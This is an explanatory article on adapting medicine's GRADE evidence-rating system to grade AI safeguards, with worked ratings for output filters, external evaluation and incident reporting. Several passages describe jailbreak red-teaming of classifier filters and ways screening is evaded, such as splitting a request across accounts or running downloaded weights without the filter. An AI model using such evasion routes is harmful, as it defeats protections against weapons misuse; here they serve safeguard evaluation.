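# Grading recommended AI safeguards by strength, certainty of evidence and urgency

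## Recommended safeguards for AI and what a grade could say about them

An AI safety framework is a document in which a government, standards body, company or group of experts recommends or requires safeguards. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures meant to reduce harm from AI systems, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen, or a board committee that reads the safety team's reports. Most frameworks list safeguards without rating how much each one helps or how good the evidence for it is, so a reader with a limited budget has little basis for deciding what to do first. Medicine has graded its recommendations for decades, partly to help with this sort of choice, and AI safety might be able to borrow the practice.

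### The list of 831 safeguards

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 distinct safeguards that a team led from MIT extracted from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025. The team classified 295 as operational processes such as testing and monitoring, 248 as governance, 171 as transparency and 101 as technical and security measures. The other 16, including "avoiding hype", did not fit any of these categories.

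This database gives each safeguard an identifier, a name and usually a description. A safety lead at a mid-sized company could understand the options from these entries but would need more information to choose between them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy does not evaluate the safeguards' effectiveness, cost or interactions.

Testing and auditing has 127 entries and model alignment (training a model to follow human values and intentions) has nine, but these counts can't show that testing matters more, because they depend heavily on how finely each document's writers divided their advice. The Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied 203 entries and a 2023 UK government document supplied 170, together 45% of the list. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice supplied 16. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an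 earlier write-up of the same work by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, warns against treating frequency as importance and identifies alignment as a rarely mentioned category that is fundamental to catastrophic risk.

Many entries on the list don't name the risk they address. Of the 13 documents, seven link their safeguards to risks explicitly, two do so by implication and four not at all. Nobody can grade a safeguard without knowing which harm it should reduce, just as nobody can grade a pill without knowing which disease it should treat.

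Broad labels also make grading difficult. "Risk management" covers 125 entries, and the MIT team found that the term includes both a formal method of hazard analysis and the checks a firm makes before buying an AI product. When an earlier survey asked AI experts about "enterprise risk management", 26% answered "I don't know". A single grade for risk management would average over practices that have little in common.

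### What current frameworks rank

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, each divided into outcomes that an organisation should reach. NIST says the framework's actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered series of steps. Organisations using the framework rank their risks, rather than the actions, by impact, likelihood and the resources available to deal with them. The Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion, ties each suggested action to particular risks. This helps a reader who already knows which risk to worry about, but it doesn't help much with choosing among the dozens of actions listed for that risk.

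The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and contains ten commitments. Developers who sign must use "appropriate" safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. The chapter does not rank these examples by merit. Here too, developers rank risks, defining the tiers in advance and stating which they will accept.

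The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers, takes a more descriptive approach. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five families:

- limiting what a model knows
- shaping how it behaves
- detecting and blocking dangerous use
- controlling who has access and what the model itself can reach
- helping outsiders such as governments to defend themselves

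The Forum does not grade or rank the safeguards. It says that which ones suit a model depends on the model and on how the developer releases it.

Even so, the prose contains many verdicts. Developers should combine data filtering with other measures. Targeted unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge after training, may be reversible with modest effort. The field lacks reliable ways to assess whether alignment training has worked. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to a ranking when it says that developers rely more on safeguards applied after deployment than on experimental ways of limiting capability, because they can implement and assess the post-deployment safeguards more reliably. A reader could put together a rough order from remarks like these, but another reader might well come up with a different one.

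### The White House accord

The choice of safeguards now has a date attached. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business appears in some accounts under the name xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text has four layers:

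1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among other risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
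4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. A company that falls short therefore faces no penalty under the accord itself. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

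The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is softer, as the companies only "will aim to" have it meet by the same January date, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

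A minimum standard sorts safeguards into two ranks, those every model must have and those that are optional. The six companies gave themselves about eight weeks from the December meeting to decide which safeguards belong in each. The reported terms list areas to monitor but give no basis for preferring one safeguard to another. The auditors may not supply that basis, because an auditor can confirm that a filter is switched on and catches what the company expects it to catch without knowing whether it makes an attack less likely. The companies' choices may also outlast the accord, because its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

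### Two grading systems from medicine

Medical panels also have to choose among many options that might help. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, is the most widely used system for rating health evidence and advice. An international working group of researchers and guideline writers has developed it since 2000 for panels that write clinical guidelines, and more than one hundred organisations use it, including the World Health Organization. GRADE panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

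The US government set up the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) in 1984. This panel of volunteer experts in prevention and primary care advises clinicians on services, such as cancer screening, for people without symptoms. It gives each service a single letter: A, B, C, D or I.

### Four quantities that one grade can confuse

A grade for an AI safeguard could refer to at least four different things.

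| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Size of effect | How much less harm occurs with the safeguard than without it |
| Certainty of evidence | How confident one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a stated threshold, or within a stated range |
| Strength of recommendation | How confident a panel is that following its advice does more good than harm, and so how widely the advice should apply |
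| Urgency | How much a delay in deciding would cost, given how soon the harm may come, how large it is and whether anyone can undo it |

A rating of "high certainty" or "low certainty" is meaningful only with a stated threshold for the size of the effect. Suppose the evidence puts a safeguard's effect somewhere between a 5% and a 90% cut in some harm (the numbers are invented). From the same studies, one can then be quite certain that the safeguard does some good but quite uncertain that it cuts the harm by at least half.

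Screening a model's outputs for help with biological weapons shows how widely the four can differ. Typically, a second program checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks the dangerous ones. That program may be another language model with a one-line instruction to flag harmful text, or a classifier, a model trained specifically for the job.

The **size of effect** looks large on the things developers can test. The Frontier Model Forum reports that even a language model given a simple yes-or-no instruction can reach high accuracy and reduce the success of attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, trained on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find universal jailbreaks (prompting tricks that work across many forbidden questions).

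The **certainty of evidence** depends on the claim. One can be fairly sure that a good filter stops most direct requests, but much less sure that it halves the number of attacks, because the tests count blocked answers rather than attacks on people, which are the harm that matters. A blocked user might find the same information in a textbook or use another company's model. They might also split the request into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, which is a known weakness of screening by an instructed language model. A user who does get the answer might still fail in the laboratory. Nobody has a count of the attacks that screening prevented, and such attacks are rare enough that a useful count may never exist. The Forum adds that test results depend on how closely the test resembles real use, and that a safeguard can get weaker as attackers learn.

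**Strength of recommendation.** A panel could still strongly recommend screening to a company that runs a very capable model on its own servers. Screening uses some computing power, adds some delay and wrongly refuses some vaccine researchers, but these drawbacks are tolerable, and special access for verified users can ease the last one. Based on the same laboratory evidence about the filter, the recommendation would be much weaker for a company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

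**Urgency** depends on what the model can do and how soon it will be released. If a model due next month could guide a novice through making a pathogen, waiting a year for better studies might lead to an irreversible catastrophe, a pandemic. If the model knows little biology, the same wait adds almost no risk. The filter's test scores don't affect the urgency in either case.

A safeguard's effect can also be small but well established. One example is a crude screen that blocks any answer containing a word from a fixed list of pathogen names. The screen behaves the same way every time, so a tester can be nearly sure of what it does, but it does very little because a user can ask the model to call the pathogen something else. The trained classifier's effect, by contrast, may be large but is poorly established. Both could get a middling grade, such as a B, even though the classifier needs better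 studies and the word list needs to be replaced.

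## How GRADE rates the certainty of evidence

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence for a single claim about a single outcome, such as "this drug prevents strokes", not for the drug as a whole or the advice to take it. The rating can be high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers follow a fixed series of steps to reach it before a guideline panel considers its recommendation.

### Framing the question

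Reviewers first write down the population, the measure they are studying (the "intervention" in medicine), the comparison and the outcomes. For example, they might ask "In adults with an irregular heartbeat, how do blood thinners compare with no treatment for strokes, deaths and serious bleeding?" because "Do blood thinners work?" is too vague to rate.

The panel also decides which outcomes are critical to the decision and which are important but not critical (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, *GRADE Handbook*, 2013). For a blood thinner, strokes and serious bleeding would be critical, and bruises probably wouldn't be. Reviewers then search for every relevant study, estimate the effect on each outcome and rate the evidence for each outcome separately, since a trial can be good evidence on one outcome and poor evidence on another. For example, knowing which treatment they got may affect how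 patients report pain, but it can't change the count of deaths.

### Where the rating starts

GRADE initially rates the certainty of evidence from randomised trials as high and from observational studies as low. In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned by chance, so the two groups should be similar in every other way, including ways that nobody measured. In an observational study, patients and doctors choose the treatment, so the groups may differ in other ways that affect their health, which epidemiologists call confounding. For example, people who take a vitamin may also exercise more, and researchers who adjust for exercise may still miss something else that keeps these people healthy.

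Studies that follow only treated people usually provide very low certainty evidence, because they have no untreated group for comparison. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified version of GRADE, makes an exception for harms that almost never happen without the treatment. One study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found that 0.85 per 1,000 were admitted to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels rarely perforate on their own in any given month, so this is strong evidence of harm even without a control group.

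### Five reasons to rate down

Each of five problems can lower the rating by one level, or by two if it is severe.

Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers ran their studies, such as letting patients know which treatment they got or losing track of dropouts. Under Core GRADE, reviewers class each study as low or high risk and check how much of the pooled result comes from the high-risk ones. In a review of azithromycin for gum disease, three high-risk trials carried 85% of the weight and the only low-risk trial had 28 patients, so the reviewers rated down the certainty of the evidence. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, steroids shortened hospital stays by one day in the low-risk trials, which carried 69% of the weight, and by 4.4 days in the high-risk trials. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials alone, so they did not need to rate down.

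Reviewers also leave the rating unchanged if the bias would have worked against the finding. For example, malaria trials of the drug primaquine weren't blinded, and doctors who know a patient is taking an extra drug tend to blame symptoms on it. The trials still didn't show more side effects with primaquine, so the lack of blinding made that result more believable.

Inconsistency means that the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose half of the trials of a painkiller find strong relief and the other half find none. If the trials that found relief all used a higher dose, reviewers can report a separate effect for each dose. If they can't find an explanation like this, they rate down the certainty of the evidence.

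Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the question, and it can affect any of the question's four parts. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the population changed after the trials had ended. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variants spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised them much less well. A World Health Organization panel concluded that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs.

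The measure can also differ. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants, an invitation to have a colonoscopy reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, but many of those invited never went. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction for those who went. The 18% figure is direct evidence for a health ministry deciding whether to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to go.

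An unfair comparison causes the same problem. Manufacturers of newer antipsychotics made their drugs' side effects seem milder than they were by comparing the drugs with excessive doses of an older one, haloperidol.

The most troublesome mismatch occurs when researchers measure a surrogate outcome in place of the harm that matters. People with kidney failure often have disturbed levels of calcium and phosphate, which can lead to broken bones. A drug that corrects those levels might not prevent fractures, so reviewers should rate the evidence down by two levels. Bone density is probably a better guide to fractures, so rating down by one level may be enough when a trial measures that instead.

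Indirect evidence can provide more certainty than direct evidence. One review team asked whether mechanical heart valves, which require blood thinners, cause more bleeding than tissue valves in patients on dialysis. Observational studies of these patients provided very low certainty evidence. The team turned to five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, where it roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. They rated that evidence down once for indirectness, which left it at moderate certainty.

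Publication bias arises when researchers or companies leave disappointing studies unpublished. The US Food and Drug Administration held records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as though they were positive. Someone who read only the journals would have found 48 apparently positive trials and three others. Reviewers seldom have a regulator's files, so they may have to lower their certainty rating because they suspect publication bias, for instance when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

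Imprecision means that the studies are too small to estimate the effect precisely. A review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, found 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than with standard doses. The 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) advises rating down by two levels.

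### Three reasons to rate up

Observational evidence can also move up from low, provided that reviewers found no reason to rate it down.

One reason to raise the rating is a large effect, because few confounders are strong enough to create one. A relative risk (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating by one level, and a value above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two. In observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating by one level. Some treatments, such as adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, work so obviously that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile.

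Another reason to raise the certainty rating is a dose-response gradient, in which more treatment brings more effect. After prostate surgery, each additional gray (the unit of radiation dose) of radiotherapy was associated with a 2% increase in relapse-free survival. But gradients can mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer became more common as people drank more coffee, when the real cause was smoking and the heaviest smokers also drank the most coffee.

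Reviewers can also rate evidence up if confounding would have hidden the effect. Suppose doctors give a new drug mostly to their sickest patients, and those patients still live longer than the rest. The true benefit is then probably larger than the study shows. *Judgements about the quality of evidence*, from SUPPORT Summaries, which summarises health research for policymakers, applies the same logic to safety. If every plausible bias would exaggerate a harm and a study still finds little or none, reviewers can be more confident that the treatment is safe.

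### The overall rating

The overall rating is the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. If there is high-certainty evidence that a blood thinner prevents strokes but only low-certainty evidence on serious bleeding, the overall rating is low, because the decision to use the drug depends on both outcomes.

Under this rule, the overall rating depends heavily on which outcomes the panel calls critical. If the panel decided that bleeding was important rather than critical, the overall rating would rise to high without any new studies. Schünemann and colleagues have panels finalize the list of critical outcomes after seeing the evidence. A panel can then add a harm that nobody expected, but it can also drop an outcome because the evidence on it is poor.

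### How the threshold changes the rating

The GRADE working group has defined certainty in relation to a threshold or range since 2017. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) keeps this definition but drops a threshold classification scheme that had confused users.

Reviewers can set the threshold at no effect, which GRADE users call the null, or at the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. Take an invented trial in which 20 of 1,000 treated people have a heart attack, against 30 of 1,000 untreated people. The relative risk is 20/30, or 0.67. To find the 95% interval, a statistician takes the logarithm of the relative risk, whose standard error here is

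√(1/20 − 1/1,000 + 1/30 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.285,

goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converts back. The result is an interval from about 0.38 to 1.17.

Reviewers then convert the relative risk into absolute numbers, because halving a risk could mean going from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and patients care about the difference. Multiplying the untreated risk of 30 heart attacks per 1,000 people by the relative risk gives 20 per 1,000, with an interval from about 11 to 35. The treatment therefore leads to 10 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 (from about 19 fewer to 5 more).

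If the best estimate is larger than the minimal important difference, reviewers rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it is smaller, they rate their certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference. In both cases, they lower the rating if the interval crosses the threshold. The table shows the result for this trial, assuming the trial has no other problems and the same threshold applies to benefit and harm.

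| Smallest difference that counts | Claim under rating | Position of the interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | The treatment prevents heart attacks | Includes no effect | Moderate |
| 5 per 1,000 | The treatment has an important benefit | Crosses the threshold for benefit and just about reaches the one for harm | Moderate or low |
| 15 per 1,000 | The treatment makes little or no difference | Crosses the threshold for benefit | Moderate |
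| 20 per 1,000 | The treatment makes little or no difference | Lies between the two thresholds | High |

So the same 50 heart attacks can support high certainty that the treatment hardly matters or low certainty that it matters a good deal.

The choice of threshold also affects real reviews. Trials of steroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers have reason to rate down for imprecision if the threshold is 10 deaths per 1,000, but not if it is 5.

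Each level of certainty has its own standard wording. Reviewers write that a treatment "improves" an outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate and "may improve" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that they are "very uncertain" about the effect. Guyatt and colleagues suggest using these words to settle doubtful cases, so that reviewers rate the certainty down twice if "may" seems more honest than "likely".

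Evidence can be rated down for imprecision even when the interval stays clear of the threshold. Suppose only 10 treated people had had a heart attack, compared with the same 30 untreated people. The relative risk would be 0.33, with an interval from about 0.16 to 0.68, which rules out no effect. But very large effects in early trials often fail to replicate. For effects this large, Core GRADE users divide the upper end of the interval by the lower end and consider rating down twice if the ratio is 3 or more. Here it is about 4. If the ratio is below 3, they check whether the studies together include as many people as a single trial would need to detect a modest effect. To detect a 25% reduction from a risk of 30 per 1,000, a trial would need about 14,000 people.

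Guyatt and colleagues want the minimal important difference to reflect the values of patients or the public, but they acknowledge that evidence on those values is usually limited. Reviewers who set the threshold at no effect can mostly leave this judgment to the guideline panel, but when the best estimate is close to zero, they still have to decide how small an effect counts as "little or no difference".

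### Core GRADE and the plan to automate ratings

Core GRADE appeared in the BMJ in 2025 as a series of seven articles. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, says the series was needed because two decades of papers had left users with out-of-date and poorly organised guidance. The series covers only comparisons of one treatment with one alternative.

Core GRADE also requires fewer judgments from reviewers. Earlier guidance included additional thresholds for moderate and large effects, but users struggled with them, and Guyatt and colleagues thought they added little of importance. Flow charts now help reviewers decide whether to rate down once or twice. *Core GRADE 4* lists only a large effect and a dose-response gradient as reasons for rating up.

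The GRADE Working Group hasn't formally endorsed Core GRADE. The minimum requirements in the group's *What is GRADE?*, updated in 2023, still include considering confounding that would have hidden an effect. The group is also replacing its handbook with the GRADE Book. Cochrane (2025), the organisation behind many of medicine's systematic reviews, describes the book as a major change in method based on decision thresholds. Core GRADE gives people who found GRADE confusing a simpler guide, but they now have to check which version a review followed.

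The working group is building a program called GRADErater to help with the ratings. In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) turned the official guidance into decision rules for each reason to change a rating and had GRADE experts check them. They have built a first version and are evaluating its rules and interface before they seek the group's formal approval. They plan to add generative AI features later, and people will continue to oversee the ratings. Fixed rules should make ratings more consistent, but reviewers will still have to judge how many heart attacks per 1,000 matter to patients.

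### Agreement between raters

If two trained people often rate the same evidence differently, a rating depends as much on the rater as on the evidence. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), a team that included several of GRADE's developers, tested how closely raters agree in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. They asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, using GRADE raised the reliability of two raters from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With four raters, it reached 0.84 among the students and 0.79 among the members. Having pairs discuss the evidence and agree on a joint rating didn't improve reliability.

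This is a large improvement, although some of it may have come from the raters looking at the evidence a second time. They had also just completed two training exercises.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found much lower agreement when experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three reviews from their own centre. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For overall certainty, kappa was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis and 0.18 in one on pain after hip fractures. They couldn't calculate kappa for the third review, on torn shoulder tendons, but the two raters agreed 58% of the time.

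Imprecision was the hardest to rate consistently, with kappa around 0.2 in all three reviews. Many comparisons had no pooled estimate, so there was no single confidence interval to compare with a threshold. Some clinical areas also had no accepted threshold, and Hartling and colleagues concluded that reviewers need to set one for each outcome in advance.

Later research has been somewhat more encouraging. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* summarizes several reliability studies and reports fair to substantial agreement on overall certainty. It also cites a study in which imprecision was one of the reasons that raters applied most consistently, the opposite of Hartling's finding. Raters may have an easier job when they have a clear threshold and a pooled estimate. According to the summary, indirectness is the reason that takes the most judgment.

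### Whether high ratings hold up

Even raters who agree perfectly could be wrong. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues tested ratings against later evidence. They rated 160 bodies of evidence with a version of GRADE that US government-funded review centres use, then checked whether each estimate stayed stable as new studies came in. They compared the results with what people who write and use reviews had said they would expect from each grade.

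Only the moderate grade performed about as expected. High-certainty estimates were less stable than people expected, and many of the low and insufficient (very low) grades seemed too strict. Gartlehner and colleagues also measured how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how the team defined "stable".

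That's a poor score for a system meant to show which findings to trust. The sample included only 17 high grades, though, so the result for those is uncertain. The test also suits GRADE's original definition better than the current one. In 2004, the working group described evidence as high quality if further research was unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. Under the current threshold definition, an estimate could move from 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 15 fewer and still be consistent with a high rating if the threshold was 5 fewer. A fair test of today's ratings would count how often later studies put the effect on the other side of the threshold.

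### The objection that the criteria are arbitrary

Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, argue that GRADE's developers never justified their criteria. For example, the developers didn't explain why poor blinding should lower a trial's rating by one level, or why a high probability of reporting bias should lower it by the same amount. A badly flawed randomised trial can be rated as low certainty, the same as a well-run observational study, and Mercuri and colleagues see no reason why randomisation should make up for the flaws.

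They also object to the rules for large effects. They found the cut-offs of 2 and 5 arbitrary and point out that unknown confounders can hide an effect as easily as inflate it. The rule also penalises treatments with modest benefits, which are common. In a review of drugs that prevent further trouble in people with heart disease, only 2 of 21 studies found a relative risk below 0.5. Several large observational studies could find the same small benefit, and the evidence would still be rated low unless another reason for rating up applied.

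Mercuri and colleagues doubt that GRADE is much better than asking a room of experts to agree, since users need judgment at almost every step. Schünemann and colleagues had already conceded in the handbook that GRADE doesn't remove the need for judgment and that raters can legitimately disagree. They claim its advantage is transparency, because raters have to state each judgment, so others can see where they disagree and argue about it. Mercuri and colleagues answer that any panel could write down its reasons. That's true, but GRADE users have to do it for every outcome, under the same headings, which makes it much easier to compare one panel's reasoning with another's.

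Transparency doesn't show that the criteria are right. A reviewer can state that she took off one level for poor blinding without having evidence that one level is the correct amount. In Core GRADE, Guyatt and colleagues partly justify the criteria by citing modelling studies in which confounding was unlikely to explain a relative risk above 2 and very unlikely to explain one above 5. These studies give a reason to trust large effects, but not small, consistent ones.

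Guyatt and colleagues give less guidance on risk of bias. In three reviews they describe, one team classed a study as high risk if it had one serious flaw, another required two and the third required three. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and three questionable, but they admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, or is likely to find out. Two teams can therefore follow the rules, explain every step and still rate the same evidence differently.

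## What certainty the evidence on AI safeguards would earn

Reviewers could assess the evidence for an AI safeguard in the same steps as for a blood thinner, and the four ratings below show roughly what they would find. The ratings are illustrations made for this reference and rest on a few prominent studies, whereas a guideline panel would search for every relevant one. Each rating concerns whether the safeguard does any good at all, so the threshold is no effect.

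### What the International AI Safety Report says

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review research published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They conclude that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world is still limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to show whether harm falls when a company adopts a safeguard.

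The review covers 17 kinds of technical safeguard and gives strengths and weaknesses for each. It describes filters as a "very effective" way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they use extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. Watermarks help people trace AI-made content, but others can forge or remove them. These summaries are informative, but they don't show whether "very effective" refers to blocking test prompts or to preventing harm, or how sure the reviewers are.

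Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers lack good measures of how common and severe the newer risks are, and don't know how well safeguards work for different kinds of users or how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. Some safeguards also have a much longer record than others. Developers train almost all leading models to resist attacks, but have hardly used mathematical proofs of safety in real products.

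### Filters on a model's inputs and outputs

The outcome that matters for a filter is the number of attacks people carry out with the model's help. The comparison is the same model without the filter, relying only on its training to refuse.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of Anthropic's filters. In the first, the team invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for success. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The filters in that test were a prototype that refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks that it hadn't seen in training. The share of attacks that the model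 didn't refuse fell from 86% without the filters to less than 5% with them, a relative risk of about 0.06.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a less compute-intensive successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers for more than 1,700 hours. No attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

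The evidence starts at high certainty because the automated test compared a model with and without filters. Differences between users therefore can't explain the result, which makes this design at least as good as random assignment.

Publication bias lowers the certainty rating by one level, because everyone who wrote these two papers did the work at or with Anthropic, which sells the model that the filters protect. But Cunningham and colleagues disclosed weaknesses in the earlier filters, so a more trusting panel might not lower the rating.

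Indirectness lowers the certainty of this evidence by two levels, because blocked prompts are a distant surrogate for attacks and a blocked user can try another model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave biology novices access to models from several companies. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. The study had only 57 novices, relied on self-reports and didn't compare results with filters on and off. It can't show that any particular filter failed, but it gives a reason to doubt that blocking prompts is the same as stopping people from getting the information.

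The evidence that filters reduce attacks would earn a very low certainty rating, and reviewers would write that they are very uncertain whether filters have this effect. Without the one-level downgrade for publication bias, the rating would be low. The narrower claim that filters block most known attack prompts needs only that downgrade, so it earns a moderate rating, and reviewers would write that filters "likely" do this.

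The evidence on the drawbacks is better than the evidence on the benefit because it measures the outcome users care about, in the setting where they would encounter it. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newer filters silently alongside live traffic, and the filters flagged 0.05% of it.

### Outside evaluation before release

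Here the outcome is harm after release, and the comparison is a developer that relies on its own testing. Evaluation can reduce harm only if somebody acts on the findings by fixing, delaying or withholding the model. Cancer screening has the same limitation, since finding a tumour helps only if doctors can treat it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied more than 30 systems. Its testers found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards they tried to break, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For some kinds of request, they needed 40 times as much expert effort for one of two models released six months apart as for the other. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute also works with developers to improve their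 safeguards, so its testing may have contributed to this progress.

The evidence would start at very low certainty because the institute's record has no comparison group, like a study that follows only treated patients. Developers were strengthening their safeguards anyway, and nobody can tell from these figures how much more slowly they would have done so without outside testers.

The rating stays where it is, because it is already the lowest possible and no one has measured a reduction in harm large enough to raise it. If it could go lower, reviewers would have reasons to lower it. Bengio and colleagues report that testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and that results depend on who does the testing, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they try. They also note that there are no standardised external audits to check whether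 companies follow their own safety frameworks.

The resulting rating is very low. The case is much stronger for the claim that outside testers can find weaknesses in systems that already have safeguards. As in the colonoscopy study, this claim doesn't need a control group, because the developers had already had a chance to find the weaknesses and the weaknesses were still there. The claim might earn a moderate rating, but not a high one, because developers may have known about some of the weaknesses and accepted them.

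### Incident reporting

Companies and governments collect reports of AI incidents so that others can avoid repeating them. The outcome that matters is therefore whether similar incidents happen again less often than in a place or period without reporting.

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to extract the actions people took in response to the incidents. They found such actions in 6,893 articles and assigned 23,994 labels of 32 kinds. Twenty-three kinds came from the taxonomy behind the MIT team's list of 831 safeguards, and nine were new, including lawsuits, compensation and product withdrawals.

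The researchers checked 300 of the classified texts by hand, and rewording the instructions changed each label's share by only 1 to 3%. The counts are therefore probably a fair picture of what journalists report. They also show that a list drawn from frameworks can leave out a lot, since the nine new kinds received 9,629 labels. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion of the taxonomy's coverage, but that figure compares the labels given to the new kinds with the 14,365 given to the old ones, while the number of kinds grew by 39%.

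Despite its title, the study can't show what works, because Popchanovska and colleagues didn't measure whether any response prevented another incident and had no comparison group of incidents without a response. One of their categories, "Avoidance & Denial", covers organisations that reject responsibility without changing anything. A response may be common because it is cheap or a lawyer recommended it. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after it gave a customer wrong information about refunds. This presumably stopped the chatbot from making more mistakes, but Popchanovska and colleagues count it the same way as an apology.

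The study gets no starting level of certainty because it has no outcome data to rate. California's new rules on reporting incidents and the EU's code of practice, which covers serious incidents, may eventually provide some. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to judge how such requirements affect actual harm.

The certainty rating would be very low by default, though a panel could reasonably leave it blank. The panel could also look for studies of incident reporting in aviation or hospitals and rate them down for indirectness, as the heart valve reviewers did with warfarin trials in other patients.

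Even good data would be hard to interpret, because compulsory reporting will probably increase the number of reports whether or not harm increases. Reviewers would need a count of incidents that doesn't depend on the reporting rule, such as insurance claims or hospital admissions.

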